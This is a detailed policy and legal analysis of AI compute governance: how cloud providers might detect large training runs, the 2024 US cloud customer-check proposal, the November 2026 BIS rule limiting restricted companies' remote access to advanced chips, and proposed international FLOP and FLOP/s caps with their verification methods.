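In large-scale training, thousands of chips work on the same model, so they exchange data with one another at high speed and at regular intervals. They tend to do the same kind of operation at the same time, which would show up in their power draw and network use. Little data enters or leaves the cluster. In inference, small groups of chips each run their own copy of the model and hardly need to communicate with other groups. The cluster sends a steady stream of short messages to many internet addresses, and activity often dips at night when users sleep. Providers also have diagnostic tools that show which low-level programs a chip is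 running.

Heim and Egan claim that these signs let providers identify runs above 10^26 operations "with high accuracy". However, they call the work early research and report no tests. They don't say how many training runs providers would miss or how many other customers providers would wrongly flag. Their closest working example is software that some providers use to detect customers who mine cryptocurrency against the terms of service, and they acknowledge that detecting training would require different methods. In the earlier paper, they wrote more cautiously that it was not always clear what customers were using the chips for.

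Their confidence is based largely on the size of the training runs. In 2023 they estimated that a run of 10^26 operations in 60 days needed at least 48,000 H100s and cost at least $350 million, and that fewer than a dozen organisations trained at that scale. A provider would be unlikely to overlook such a customer. Cluster size has since become a weaker sign of a large training run. Reflection used about 10,500 newer, faster chips for the reinforcement learning of Beam, though the model's total training compute is probably well below 10^25 FLOP.

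Newer training methods also make usage patterns harder to interpret. In reinforcement learning, the long periods of generating answers look like inference, and only the parameter updates look like conventional training. A company that uses a finished model to produce synthetic data overnight is running inference, but the work resembles training because it has no users and no nightly dip. A customer could also try to hide a training run by sending meaningless traffic to outside addresses.

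Some providers offer "confidential computing", which makes it technically impossible for them to see a customer's data or what its software is doing. They would still have the billing records and network layout but would lose some of the more detailed signs. Heim and Egan mention proof of training, a technique still in development that would let customers confirm what they had used the chips for without revealing more. Until something like it works, the signs can give a provider reason to ask questions but are weak grounds for cutting a customer off.

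### The Commerce Department's January 2024 proposal

The Department of Commerce's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a proposed rule published on 29 January, would have required US cloud providers to verify the identity of every foreign customer and of any foreign beneficial owners, however little computing power they rented. Providers would also have had to report foreign customers that trained certain large AI models. Egan and Heim had suggested a similar combination, with light checks for everyone and thorough ones above a threshold.

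Under the proposal, a provider had to report once it had "knowledge" of a transaction that "results or could result in" the training of a covered model by or for a foreign person. Knowledge included being aware of a high probability, so a provider could not avoid the duty by refusing to look. In one example, a US company invests in a foreign one and pays partly in cloud credits. The US company has to report if it has reason to believe that the recipient will use the credits to train a covered model. In another example, a model is not covered when training begins, but changes during training bring it within the definition, and the transaction then becomes reportable.

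The report was due within 15 days and had to include:

- the customer's name, address, payment details and internet addresses
- the estimated number of operations, the start and end dates, and the type of chip
- how the customer protected its model weights, and any breaches in the previous four years

The proposal covered large models that could help with malicious cyber activity, such as finding software vulnerabilities or spreading disinformation, and that either met the technical conditions of a dual-use foundation model or had other "technical parameters of concern". A cloud provider can hardly judge this before a model exists, so the department planned to publish technical conditions separately, and any model that met them would be covered. Those conditions might include a figure for pre-training compute, but the proposal itself did not give one.

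The 2023 executive order's interim conditions for these models required both the 10^26 figure and the capacity limit for clusters to be met. If the department had kept those conditions, the 300-day run on 10,000 H100s would not have been covered, because the cluster is too small.

ChinaTalk's *Can BIS Control the Cloud*, a commentary on the proposal, argued that providers needed a clearer definition they could apply before training began. The law firm Wilson Sonsini's *First Proposed Rules Under Biden AI Order Issued* warned that a broad definition could produce reports on nearly every foreign party that trained an AI model. Even if the figure is known, the words "could result in" are unclear, because the proposal doesn't say which calculation determines what "could" happen. A foreign customer that rents 10,000 H100s for 120 days could use 1.03 × 10^26 operations at peak rate, but would use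 only about 4.1 × 10^25 at 40% utilisation.

Comments on the proposed rule closed on 29 April 2024. A March 2025 copy of AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* still listed the rule as proposed, and the department does not appear to have finalised it since. The revocation of the 2023 executive order removed the instruction behind the training reports, but the identity checks had a separate basis in an order that President Trump signed in January 2021. The customer checks now in force for advanced chips come from the November 2026 rule on remote access.

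### Privacy, cost and lost customers

When the Department of Commerce first asked for views in 2021, companies and others raised privacy among other concerns, and wanted any rule to be consistent with European and Californian data-protection law. The department replied that the information was either unprotected or covered by exemptions, and it left out national identification numbers as too burdensome to verify. Egan and Heim address a different concern, that providers would inspect their customers' work. They point out that providers already record chip-hours for billing and would not need access to code or data. This is a good answer to concerns about trade secrets but does little to address those about personal data, because their list of possible checks includes the home addresses, birth dates and government identification numbers of a company's owners and key staff.

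The cost of customer checks depends mainly on how many customers a rule covers. Heim and Egan cite an estimate that complying with financial-crime rules cost $56.7 billion in the United States and Canada in 2022. But they argue that the banking rules cover every customer and every transaction over $10,000, whereas a threshold of 10^26 operations would affect a few companies that can afford to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training.

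This reply doesn't apply to the 2024 proposal, which required identity checks on all foreign customers. The Department of Commerce estimated the cost at between $270,672 and $171.7 million, mainly because it did not know whether the rule would apply to about 25 companies or more than 1,800. The higher count includes every US telecommunications reseller, most of which probably don't resell cloud services. Small companies still had reason to be concerned. i2Coalition's *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) came from a trade group for hosting companies, data centres and other internet businesses, most of them small or medium-sized. The department refused to exempt small providers as a class, arguing that attackers could use them instead. A provider of any size could apply for an exemption from the identity checks if it had a strong programme against abuse.

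Some of the 2021 commenters also expected foreign customers to move to providers based outside the United States, because the planned rule would let the government block accounts from particular countries or people. The department replied that it would consider the competitive harm before using this power. Heim and Egan think that customers would be slow to leave at first, because US companies own most of the world's large data centres, and because data laws and the need for fast connections tie many customers to a region. They concede that the United States could not keep such a scheme effective alone. Over time, customers could choose less regulated countries, and US providers could transfer their overseas data centres to foreign companies outside the rules. They propose that other countries with large data centres adopt the same checks, as governments have done for banks through the Financial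 Action Task Force, an international body that sets standards against money laundering. If customers left anyway, the United States could threaten to withhold chips from countries that refused to take part.

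## The November 2026 US rule on remote access to chips

Chinese companies that could not buy advanced chips such as the H100 could also pay to use them remotely in data centres outside the United States, for example in Malaysia. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a US licence to supply such chips to a company headquartered in China, even one that operates elsewhere. But the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had long treated renting out computing power as a service. Its guidance, as quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), placed that service outside the export rules because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user".

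Many companies seem to have done so. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were regularly among the ten largest importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), a law-firm commentary. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a January 2025 podcast, the chip analyst Dylan Patel said that ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, was a top customer of Oracle, Google and several other cloud providers. He estimated that Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, roughly what Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. These figures don't show how much of the capacity Chinese companies rented, and smugglers probably sent some of the imported chips on to China.

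BIS moved towards restricting rentals in May 2025 with a policy statement, issued the same day it announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* describes the statement. If a data centre trained AI models for companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country, its chip suppliers were to treat this as a warning sign of possible weapons or military-intelligence use. The statement set no limit on how much computing power a Chinese company could rent.

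Congress considered a broader solution, the Remote Access Security Act, which would have given BIS explicit power to restrict foreign adversaries' access to chips through cloud services. BIS had argued for the bill, apparently because it assumed it needed a change in the law. The bill had some support in both parties, but according to WilmerHale it had not become law as of 18 November 2026.

The rule took effect on 19 November 2026 as an interim final rule, so companies have to comply while the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is still collecting comments. BIS (2026) said the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. It also named the Treasury and the National Security Council as the rule's drafters, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement within the government about whether to issue it.

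### What section 744.24 requires

The central provision is section 744.24 of the Export Administration Regulations. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers covered chips needs a licence if they know that the chips are destined for a data centre that gives, or will give, restricted companies access to more than 12 million aggregate total processing performance (TPP). For this purpose, a company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. The provision covers most advanced AI chips, the servers that contain them, and related software and technology.

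The limit applies to the computing power that restricted companies can use, regardless of the data centre's size. A Norwegian data centre with 100,000 H100s and only European customers needs no licence under this section, but one with 1,000 H100s needs a licence if it rents all of them to a Chinese company.

Legally, the licence is for the chips and not for the rental service, but BIS can still require one for rentals that begin long after the chips arrive. It treats a change from a permitted to a prohibited use as a "transfer (in-country)", even if the chips stay in the same racks with the same owner. Suppose a Japanese operator buys 5,000 H100s to serve Japanese customers and two years later agrees to rent 800 of them to a Chinese company. The operator would need a US licence for the rental, even if it had no part in importing the chips. WilmerHale notes that the rule makes no exception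 for US companies' data centres abroad.

The provision doesn't cover chips inside the United States. The regulations define an in-country transfer as one within a foreign country, and a chip located in Texas hasn't been exported, as National Law Review points out. Section 744.24 therefore doesn't stop a Chinese company from renting 10,000 H100s there. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal on customer checks would at least have required the US provider to identify the customer.

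As in the 2024 proposal, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability. To show that it lacked knowledge, a chip supplier must obtain information about the data centre's own customer checks, including whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls any customer. If the data centre refuses or cannot answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. A supplier that ships without a licence must also warn the buyer that switching later to a prohibited use needs authorisation, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

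The requirement still applies when the chips are built into a foreign product, such as a server made in Taiwan with Nvidia chips. US export law often exempts foreign-made goods with only a small share of US content, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) explains that companies cannot use this exemption if they know that the chips will be put to a restricted use.

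The same rule requires a licence for shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the quantity or purpose. BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal in these countries. Recipients with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. That exemption covers only the country requirement, so an American company's data centre in Malaysia still comes under section 744.24 if it rents 800 H100s to a Chinese company.

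### What 12 million aggregate TPP amounts to

Each H100 adds 15,832 to the aggregate TPP, so 757 of them stay just below 12 million and 758 exceed it. Dividing the limit by 16 gives the speed on 16-bit numbers, in trillions of operations per second:

- 12,000,000 ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion FLOP/s, or 7.5 × 10^17 FLOP/s at peak
- 7.5 × 10^17 × 0.4 = 3.0 × 10^17 FLOP/s at 40% utilisation
- 3.0 × 10^17 × 7,776,000 seconds = about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days

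At that speed, a restricted company with no licensed supplier could still train some useful models:

| Training compute | Time at the limit, 40% utilisation |
|---|---|
| Chinchilla, 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP | 23 days |
| Qwen3-8B, 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP | 67 days |
| Beam's pre-training, 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 129 days |
| EU threshold, 10^25 FLOP | 386 days |
| US state threshold, 10^26 FLOP | 10.6 years |

If the company trained with 8-bit numbers at the same utilisation, each of these times would halve, and it would reach 10^25 FLOP in a little over six months. The limit makes it impractical to train a model above 10^26 FLOP at one provider, but it is still practical to train a mid-sized model like those developers now publish.

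The 2023 executive order's limit for clusters, 10^20 operations per second, was about 133 times the new limit at 16 bits. The order required every owner of a large cluster to report it, so a low limit would have produced reports from many harmless owners. Section 744.24 applies only where restricted companies are among the users, and most data centres can avoid it by limiting what they rent to those companies. WilmerHale calls the new limit "notably low". It is less than half of the 26.9 million TPP that one buyer could have imported each year without a licence under the AI Diffusion Rule.

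The new limit is also low compared with BIS's May 2025 advice to exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts. If each H100 takes about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, 10 megawatts supplies roughly 7,000 chips. A cluster of 758 H100s, which is enough to exceed the new limit, needs about 1.1 megawatts.

Newer chips reach the limit in smaller numbers. The following figures come from National Law Review:

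| Hardware | Approximate TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| GB200 rack with 72 chips | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| GB300 rack with 72 chips | 3,888,000 | 4 |

Groups of chips with equal TPP can train at different speeds. The B300 has 1.5 times the TPP of the B200 because it is faster at 4-bit arithmetic, but the two chips are about equally fast at 16 bits. A restricted company training at 16 bits would therefore train only about two thirds as fast on 222 B300s as on 333 B200s, although both groups are just under the limit.

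The provision limits capacity, regardless of how long a customer uses the chips. A Chinese company that rents 1,500 H100s for a single day has access to almost 24 million aggregate TPP, twice the limit, although it can do only about 5.1 × 10^22 FLOP of work at 40% utilisation. A company that rents 757 H100s for three years stays below the limit but can use 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly three times the EU's threshold for a model with systemic risk. The limit also does not distinguish between training and inference.

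### Linked sites

The limit of 12 million aggregate TPP applies to the computing power available at one data centre or across "linked data centers", so an operator can't avoid it by keeping each linked site below the limit. BIS defines linked data centres as facilities whose network connections let them share resources, workloads or data "as a unified whole", including "digitally-linked infrastructure, not just physically-linked infrastructure". If a cloud provider rents 400 H100s in Dublin and 400 in Frankfurt to one Chinese company, each site supplies 6.3 million aggregate TPP. Together they supply 12.7 million, and the provider needs a licence if the sites are linked.

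The 2023 order defined a cluster much more narrowly, as machines in a single data centre with links of over 100 Gbit/s. BIS's definition depends on how an operator pools its sites, so it can cover an ordinary cloud service that moves customers' jobs between cities over connections too slow for joint training. But training across distant sites is becoming more practical. Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (2026) reports that Google plans to run a whole campus as one system, and that Cisco and Marvell are developing equipment to connect clusters in different regions. A definition limited to one data centre would soon have missed some of the largest clusters.

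Lawyers summarise the definition differently. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer describe facilities that operate together by sharing resources, balancing workloads "and" replicating data. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) uses "or" instead. The difference matters for two sites that only keep backup copies of each other's files. They would be linked if replicating data is enough, but not if they must also share computing work. The words "as a unified whole" favour the narrower reading, because backup copies alone hardly turn two data centres into one system.

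The definition does not seem to cover data centres that are unrelated to each other. A Chinese company that rents 700 H100s from each of three unconnected providers has 2,100 in total, but each provider supplies only 11.1 million aggregate TPP.

### Customers' customers

The limit can apply even when a restricted company does not rent the chips itself, because it covers computing power provided "to or for" restricted companies. BIS explains in the rule's preamble that this includes cases where a data centre's direct customer is from an unrestricted country but trains a model for a restricted company, takes part in such training, or provides models to a restricted company. Holland & Knight add that the exporter needs a licence in these cases if it has reason to know of the arrangement.

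Suppose a Singaporean company rents 2,000 H100s in Japan, with an aggregate TPP of 31.7 million. If it uses all of them to train a model for a Chinese carmaker, the data centre is clearly above the limit. But the company might instead train a general model for its own business and sell the carmaker access to it. The carmaker's requests might use only 20 chips while the other 1,980 serve customers elsewhere.

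Whether the data centre needs a licence then depends on which chips count as working "for" the carmaker. Almost any AI company with a single Chinese customer could put its data centre over the limit if all 2,000 chips count, but few would if only the 20 busy ones do. Counting only the busy chips fits the limit better, because the limit applies to the access that restricted companies receive. But the data centre would then have to find out how the AI company divides the chips among its users, and those shares may change by the hour.

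This part of the rule also overlaps with entry 4E091, the control on model weights that BIS has just repealed. The Singaporean company no longer risks needing a licence under that entry to send a closed model's weights to China. But if it trained the model for a Chinese company on chips with an aggregate TPP above 12 million, the chips needed a licence. BIS has moved the control from the finished model to the hardware, and has replaced the threshold of 10^26 FLOP of total training compute with a much lower one based on computing speed.

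Data centres may have to rewrite contracts to get the necessary information, because existing billing records show how many chips a direct customer holds but not who benefits from the work. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects operators to ask customers about their clients, and customers to change their terms of service so that they can answer.

BIS also wants data centres to look for indirect control as well as ownership, so that companies cannot escape the rule "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs". Egan and Heim's proposal for customer checks used a 25% stake as one sign of a beneficial owner, whereas BIS asks about any direct or indirect ownership or control. A small Chinese shareholding does not by itself give a company a Chinese parent. However, Holland & Knight read the due-diligence note as broadening "ultimate parent" to include control. On that reading, a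 Singaporean company with mostly local shareholders could still count as restricted if a Chinese company decides how it is run.

### The exemption for commercial recommender systems

No licence is needed if restricted companies get the computing power only for a "commercial recommender system" and the exporter files a report with BIS. Such a system chooses which products, videos or other content to show a user, based on past behaviour, earlier purchases or features of the items. It must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" for this purpose. Systems that generate new content do not qualify.

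A Chinese video company could therefore rent 5,000 H100s in Norway to rank clips for its users, although they have an aggregate TPP of 79 million. If it moved 100 of the chips to writing captions, those 100 would lose the exemption, but on their own they would be far below the limit. It is unclear whether the remaining 4,900 would stay exempt. They would if "only" applies to each system separately. But if it applies to everything the data centre does for restricted companies, the captions would make all 5,000 chips count towards the limit, and the data centre would need a licence.

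Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) says the exemption may benefit social media and shopping platforms, but lists its details among the open questions. The exemption could be hard to apply when a recommender uses a language model to turn product descriptions into numbers that it can compare. The finished system suggests products and doesn't generate text, but the language model inside it was designed for general use, so a strict official could deny that the system was "exclusively designed" to recommend.

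Enforcing the exemption is another problem. The same chips can switch from ranking videos to training a chatbot within a day, and a bill for chip-hours looks the same in both cases. Power and network data might reveal a large training run, but recommender systems also need training. A data centre that relies on the exemption has to trust the customer's description of the work or inspect the customer's software.

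As of 27 November 2026, the main later guidance on BIS's web page on current issues, *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls*, consisted of instructions for the exemption reports. BIS warned there that the instructions could change.

### The older majority-user test

BIS also claims that some rentals have required a licence since November 2023, when section 744.23(a)(3) took effect. That section requires a licence for advanced chips that are "for an entity" headquartered in a restricted country. CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes guidance of 31 May 2026, which confirmed that the requirement covers foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. According to BIS's preamble to the November 2026 rule, "for an entity" also covers cases where a restricted company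 bought the chips indirectly or was the "exclusive or primary" remote user of a data centre, with more than 50% of its total compute.

BIS says that the provision has never been limited to the companies that receive the chips. It advises anyone who violated the provision to submit a voluntary self-disclosure, a report to the government that can reduce a penalty. National Law Review treats this as a retroactive ban, since many companies had thought rentals were lawful. The wording allows BIS's reading, because a company can buy chips "for" a customer who will only use them remotely. But the 2023 text did not mention remote users or a 50% share, and BIS's guidance on cloud computing supported the opposite reading. A company that relied on that guidance would have a reasonable defence, at least on the question of intent.

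The older test depends on the restricted company's share of a data centre, while section 744.24 uses an absolute amount. They can give opposite results:

| H100s in the data centre | H100s one restricted company uses | Aggregate TPP used | Majority-user test | 12 million limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 600 | 9.5 million | licence | no licence |
| 1,000 | 800 | 12.7 million | licence | licence |
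| 100,000 | 500 | 7.9 million | no licence | no licence |
| 100,000 | 5,000 | 79 million | no licence | licence |

The majority-user test does not cover a company that rents less than half of a very large data centre. A Chinese company using 49,000 of a data centre's 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation could reach 10^26 FLOP in about 60 days. The absolute limit covers this case. The older majority-user test is still useful against small data centres that exist mainly to serve one restricted company, because it has no minimum size beyond the controls on the chips themselves.

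"Total compute" is ambiguous when a data centre is half empty. If a Chinese company uses 400 of 1,000 H100s and all other users together use 100, it has 40% of the capacity but 80% of the use. BIS refers to a remote user of the data centre's "computing capacity", which suggests that idle chips count towards the total. The wording also describes a single primary user, so two unrelated Chinese companies with 30% each would not qualify, although together they would have most of the capacity.

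### What remains unclear

It is also unclear whether to add customers together under the 12 million limit. Suppose three unrelated Chinese companies each rent 300 H100s from one data centre. Each has access to 4.7 million aggregate TPP, and together they have access to 14.2 million. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer conclude that BIS has not clearly resolved whether to combine these amounts. The limit refers to access for "companies" in the plural, which favours combining them, but some law firms summarise it as access for "a company".

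The rule's purpose supports both counting restricted customers separately and counting them together. Three unrelated companies with 300 chips each cannot train a model as quickly as one company with 900, so separate limits would make sense if the concern is large training runs. But separate limits would also let a company rent more chips by spreading its rental over several customers with no visible connection, and the data centre would have to prove that its customers were independent. In late November, BIS's web page linked to the rule and the reporting instructions but had no guidance on this question. Until BIS answers it, a cautious operator will count all restricted customers together.

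Under section 744.24(b)(3), a data centre that was already providing restricted companies with a "significant volume of compute power" when the rule took effect must obtain a licence within 90 days if it wants to continue, or face "future export restrictions". BIS does not define "significant volume" there. WilmerHale think BIS probably meant the 12 million limit, and Legal 500 summarise the rule that way. If BIS meant something lower, a data centre already renting 500 H100s to a Chinese company could need a licence to continue, even though a new data centre could start renting out the same number without one.

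It is also unclear what such a licence would permit. The main provision prohibits unlicensed exports, re-exports and transfers, but an operator that installed its chips in 2025 and still serves the same customer has not shipped anything or changed the chips' use. WilmerHale notes that BIS does not identify which prohibition the licence would exempt the operator from. BIS may be using the threat of future restrictions to get around this problem, since an operator that expects to buy more US chips has a reason to comply even if its current service is lawful.

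BIS's authority for the scheme depends on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers exports of goods, software and technology. BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls", as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). BIS's best argument is that it is regulating chips according to their use, just as it already forbids exporters to supply equipment for weapons programmes. Requiring a licence for a new shipment to a data centre with Chinese customers fits this argument well.

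The case is weaker when the chips are already abroad and their owner merely gives a new customer a password. BIS had told companies that providing computing power was not an export, and it had asked Congress for the Remote Access Security Act. Opponents can cite both as evidence that existing law does not cover this kind of access. WilmerHale do not predict how a court would decide, but consider it uncertain whether the law supports every part of the rule. If Congress passed the bill, most of this argument would no longer matter for future rentals, but it would still be unclear whether unlicensed rentals between 2023 and 2026 were violations.

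The 90 days for existing data centres end on 17 February 2027, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer stress that a data centre must have its licence by then, not just have applied for it. BIS will review applications case by case but has not published the factors it will consider. Legal 500 take this to mean that BIS is open to granting licences, but point out that the rule leaves open what happens to a data centre that applies in time and is still waiting for a licence when the 90 days end. The comment period closes on 19 January 2027, so BIS would have 29 days to read the objections and change the rule before the licence deadline.

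## Proposed international limits that pair FLOP with FLOP/s

The November 2026 rule limits only the computing capacity that companies from China and other restricted countries can use abroad. Some researchers want governments to agree on limits that would apply to everyone, and to ban AI work above them in every country. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which contain figures: Scher, Abecassis and colleagues' *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Miotti and colleagues' *A Narrow Path* (2025), Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025), and the proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues for halting large training runs.

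| | Scher and colleagues | Miotti and colleagues | Aguirre | Al Ramiah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on training above | 10^24 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
| Ban on further training of existing models above | 10^23 FLOP | – | – | – |
| Approval or licence for training above | 10^22 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | – |
| Ban on speeds above | – | 10^19 FLOP/s | 10^20 FLOP/s | – |
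| Monitoring or licence for speeds above | 16 H100s (1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s) | 10^17 FLOP/s | 10^18 FLOP/s | – |

### Where the figures come from

The strictest figures come from Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They want to prevent artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until researchers know how to build it safely. They think that may take decades. The United States and China would lead their proposed coalition, and either could veto its decisions. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents the proposal as one example of a possible agreement, and Scher and colleagues call their numbers best guesses.

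Under this draft, nobody could train another model with as much compute as Qwen3-8B, which took 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP. A training run the size of Chinchilla's, at 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP, would need approval. The developer would have to report the run in advance and open its code and data to the coalition's technical staff. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only training techniques from an approved list. Runs below 10^22 FLOP would need no approval.

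The ban starts at 10^24 FLOP, less than some 2025 models took to train, because nobody knows how much computation a dangerous model would need. In a post about the figures, MIRI compares the situation to driving in fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the sensible response is to brake. MIRI also expects the computation needed for a given ability to fall to about a third each year. It assumes that the agreement would take effect one to two years after the post, when, on this estimate, 10^24 FLOP would achieve what took 3 to 9 × 10^24 at the time of writing. DeepSeek-R1, a strong model of early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24, so the ban would hold new models at roughly the level of good 2025 models.

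The limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to further training of models that already exist when the agreement starts. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Developers have published the weights of many of these models, so governments cannot stop people from using them but could still stop anyone from improving them much. Scher and colleagues chose 10^22 FLOP as the threshold for monitoring because hobbyists would not cross it by accident and models trained with that much compute have so far seemed harmless.

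The draft would require owners to keep any group of chips with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s in a declared, monitored facility, but it would not cap the size of a cluster. Chips count as one group if they are in the same place, have links between their servers that add up to more than 25 Gbit/s, or work on a job together. The 2023 executive order, by contrast, counted chips as a cluster only if they met all of its conditions. A university with three eight-chip H100 servers in one building would have to declare them, but one with two would be exactly at the limit and exempt. The limit is about 253,000 in aggregate TPP, roughly a forty-seventh of the 12 million in the November 2026 rule. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the limit would affect few private individuals.

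Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a worldwide ban on developing AI systems above a threshold that governments would agree on, to reduce the risks from advanced AI. Miotti's later *A Narrow Path* puts the ban at 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times the MIRI figure, and starts licensing at 10^25, the same as the EU's threshold. At 16 bits, the speed limits of 10^17 and 10^19 FLOP/s correspond to about 100 and 10,100 H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten list them as limits on processing speed, but do not say whether they apply to a whole data centre or only to the chips that work on one model.

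Aguirre wants to cap training to keep AI from becoming too powerful, and to cap operation to keep it from working too fast. He warns that superintelligent systems could work hundreds of times faster than people. In Keep the Future Human's *Example implementation of a gate closure*, the 10^20 FLOP/s limit applies only to inference. As a first step, the US government would ask companies to stop any new training run that might exceed 10^27 FLOP. The request would cover companies based in the United States, doing business there or using chips made there. The government would press other countries to do the same and could lift the pause if they refused.

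A limit of 10^20 FLOP/s would still allow a lot of inference. A model with 1 trillion active parameters performs about 2 × 10^12 operations per token, so chips running at the limit could generate up to 50 million tokens a second. If each copy of the model writes 100 tokens a second, half a million copies could run at once. The cap would limit the number of copies running together more than the speed of each copy.

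The 10^25 figure attributed to Al Ramiah and colleagues is less definite than the comparison suggests, although Koopmanschap is an author of both papers. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention 10^25 FLOP as an initial ceiling that regulatory proposals often cite, above which a model would attract closer scrutiny, and they mention 10^20 FLOP/s for clusters in the same way. They argue for compute thresholds in general, not for a particular figure.

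### Whether the paired limits fit together

Dividing a FLOP limit by a FLOP/s limit gives the shortest time in which a cluster at the speed limit could reach the training limit:

| Pair | At full speed | At 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s and 10^22 FLOP | 7.3 days | 18 days |
| 16 H100s and 10^23 FLOP | 73 days | 6 months |
| 16 H100s and 10^24 FLOP | 2 years | 5 years |
| Miotti: 10^17 FLOP/s and 10^25 FLOP, or 10^19 and 10^27 | 3.2 years | 7.9 years |
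| Aguirre: 10^18 FLOP/s and 10^25 FLOP, or 10^20 and 10^27 | 116 days | 289 days |

The H100 times assume 16-bit numbers. Scher and colleagues also get 7.3 days and two years, because they assume 8-bit numbers, which double the speed, and 50% utilisation, which cancels that gain.

The MIRI draft limits the size of unmonitored clusters so that a banned training run on them would be impractically slow. This works fairly well for runs of 10^24 FLOP but not for runs of 10^22 FLOP, which the draft accepts people could do on undeclared chips. It also works less well for the 10^23 FLOP limit on further training of existing models. Someone could download an open model and exceed that limit in two and a half to six months on a cluster too small to need declaring. To make that run as slow as one of 10^24 FLOP, the limit on undeclared clusters would have to fall from 16 H100s to one or two.

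Miotti's two pairs of limits have the same ratio of FLOP to FLOP/s. An owner with just under 100 H100s would need more than three years to complete a run large enough to require a licence, and the largest legal cluster would need as long to reach the banned size. Yearly inspections might therefore be enough to prevent a banned run, if the FLOP/s limit covers all the hardware working on one model. But a cluster at 10^19 FLOP/s can pass 10^25 FLOP in 12 days, so enforcing the licences would take more than yearly inspections.

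Aguirre's example applies the speed limit only to inference, so a developer could train on a cluster that exceeds it and stop just short of 10^27 FLOP. Even if the speed limit covered training, a run of 10^27 FLOP would take only four months at full speed. Because the two limits apply separately, inspectors would have to know whether chips were training a model or running one. Reinforcement learning does both, since the model generates answers during training, and the example does not specify whether generating them falls under the inference cap.

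The two figures that Al Ramiah and colleagues cite would work poorly together as bans, because a cluster running at 10^20 FLOP/s reaches 10^25 FLOP in 28 hours.

### How inspectors could check the figures

To check a FLOP/s limit, inspectors need to count the chips and look up their peak rate. Scher and colleagues would give every country 120 days to register its clusters, listing the chips' location, type, number, connections and, where available, serial numbers. Countries would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Inspectors could then compare the register with the chips in the racks.

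A training limit is harder to check, because inspectors also have to know how long the chips worked on one model. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 mechanisms on a scale from deployable to speculative. These are the ones that bear most directly on the proposed limits:

| Method | What it could show | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Site inspection | Whether the registered chips are there | Deployable now |
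| Power monitoring | Whether a site is running many chips | Deployable now for rough detection |
| Analysis of power and network data | Whether chips are training a model | Deployable now if the operator cooperates |
| Chip registry | Who holds each chip | Near-term |
| Timing a chip's replies to known servers | Roughly where the chip is | Near-term, using software |
| Records that inspectors can replay | How a developer trained a model | Needs research |
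| Operation counters on the chip | How many operations it has performed | Needs research |

The methods that would measure training FLOP directly are the least ready. With replayable records, a developer would save copies of the weights during training and record which data it used at each point. Inspectors would then repeat a few stretches of the run and check whether they get the same weights. The H100 already has operation counters, but Nvidia built them to find faults, and software can access them through the chip's firmware. Ansari cites an estimate that secure counters would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to reach enough chips.

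The more mature methods also have gaps. In one set of tests, software identified AI training from power, network and chip data with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, but nobody has systematically tested such software on operators who try to disguise their work. Ansari also found no published study of how often power monitoring raises false alarms. These could occur because other work, such as a climate simulation, can use as much electricity as a training run.

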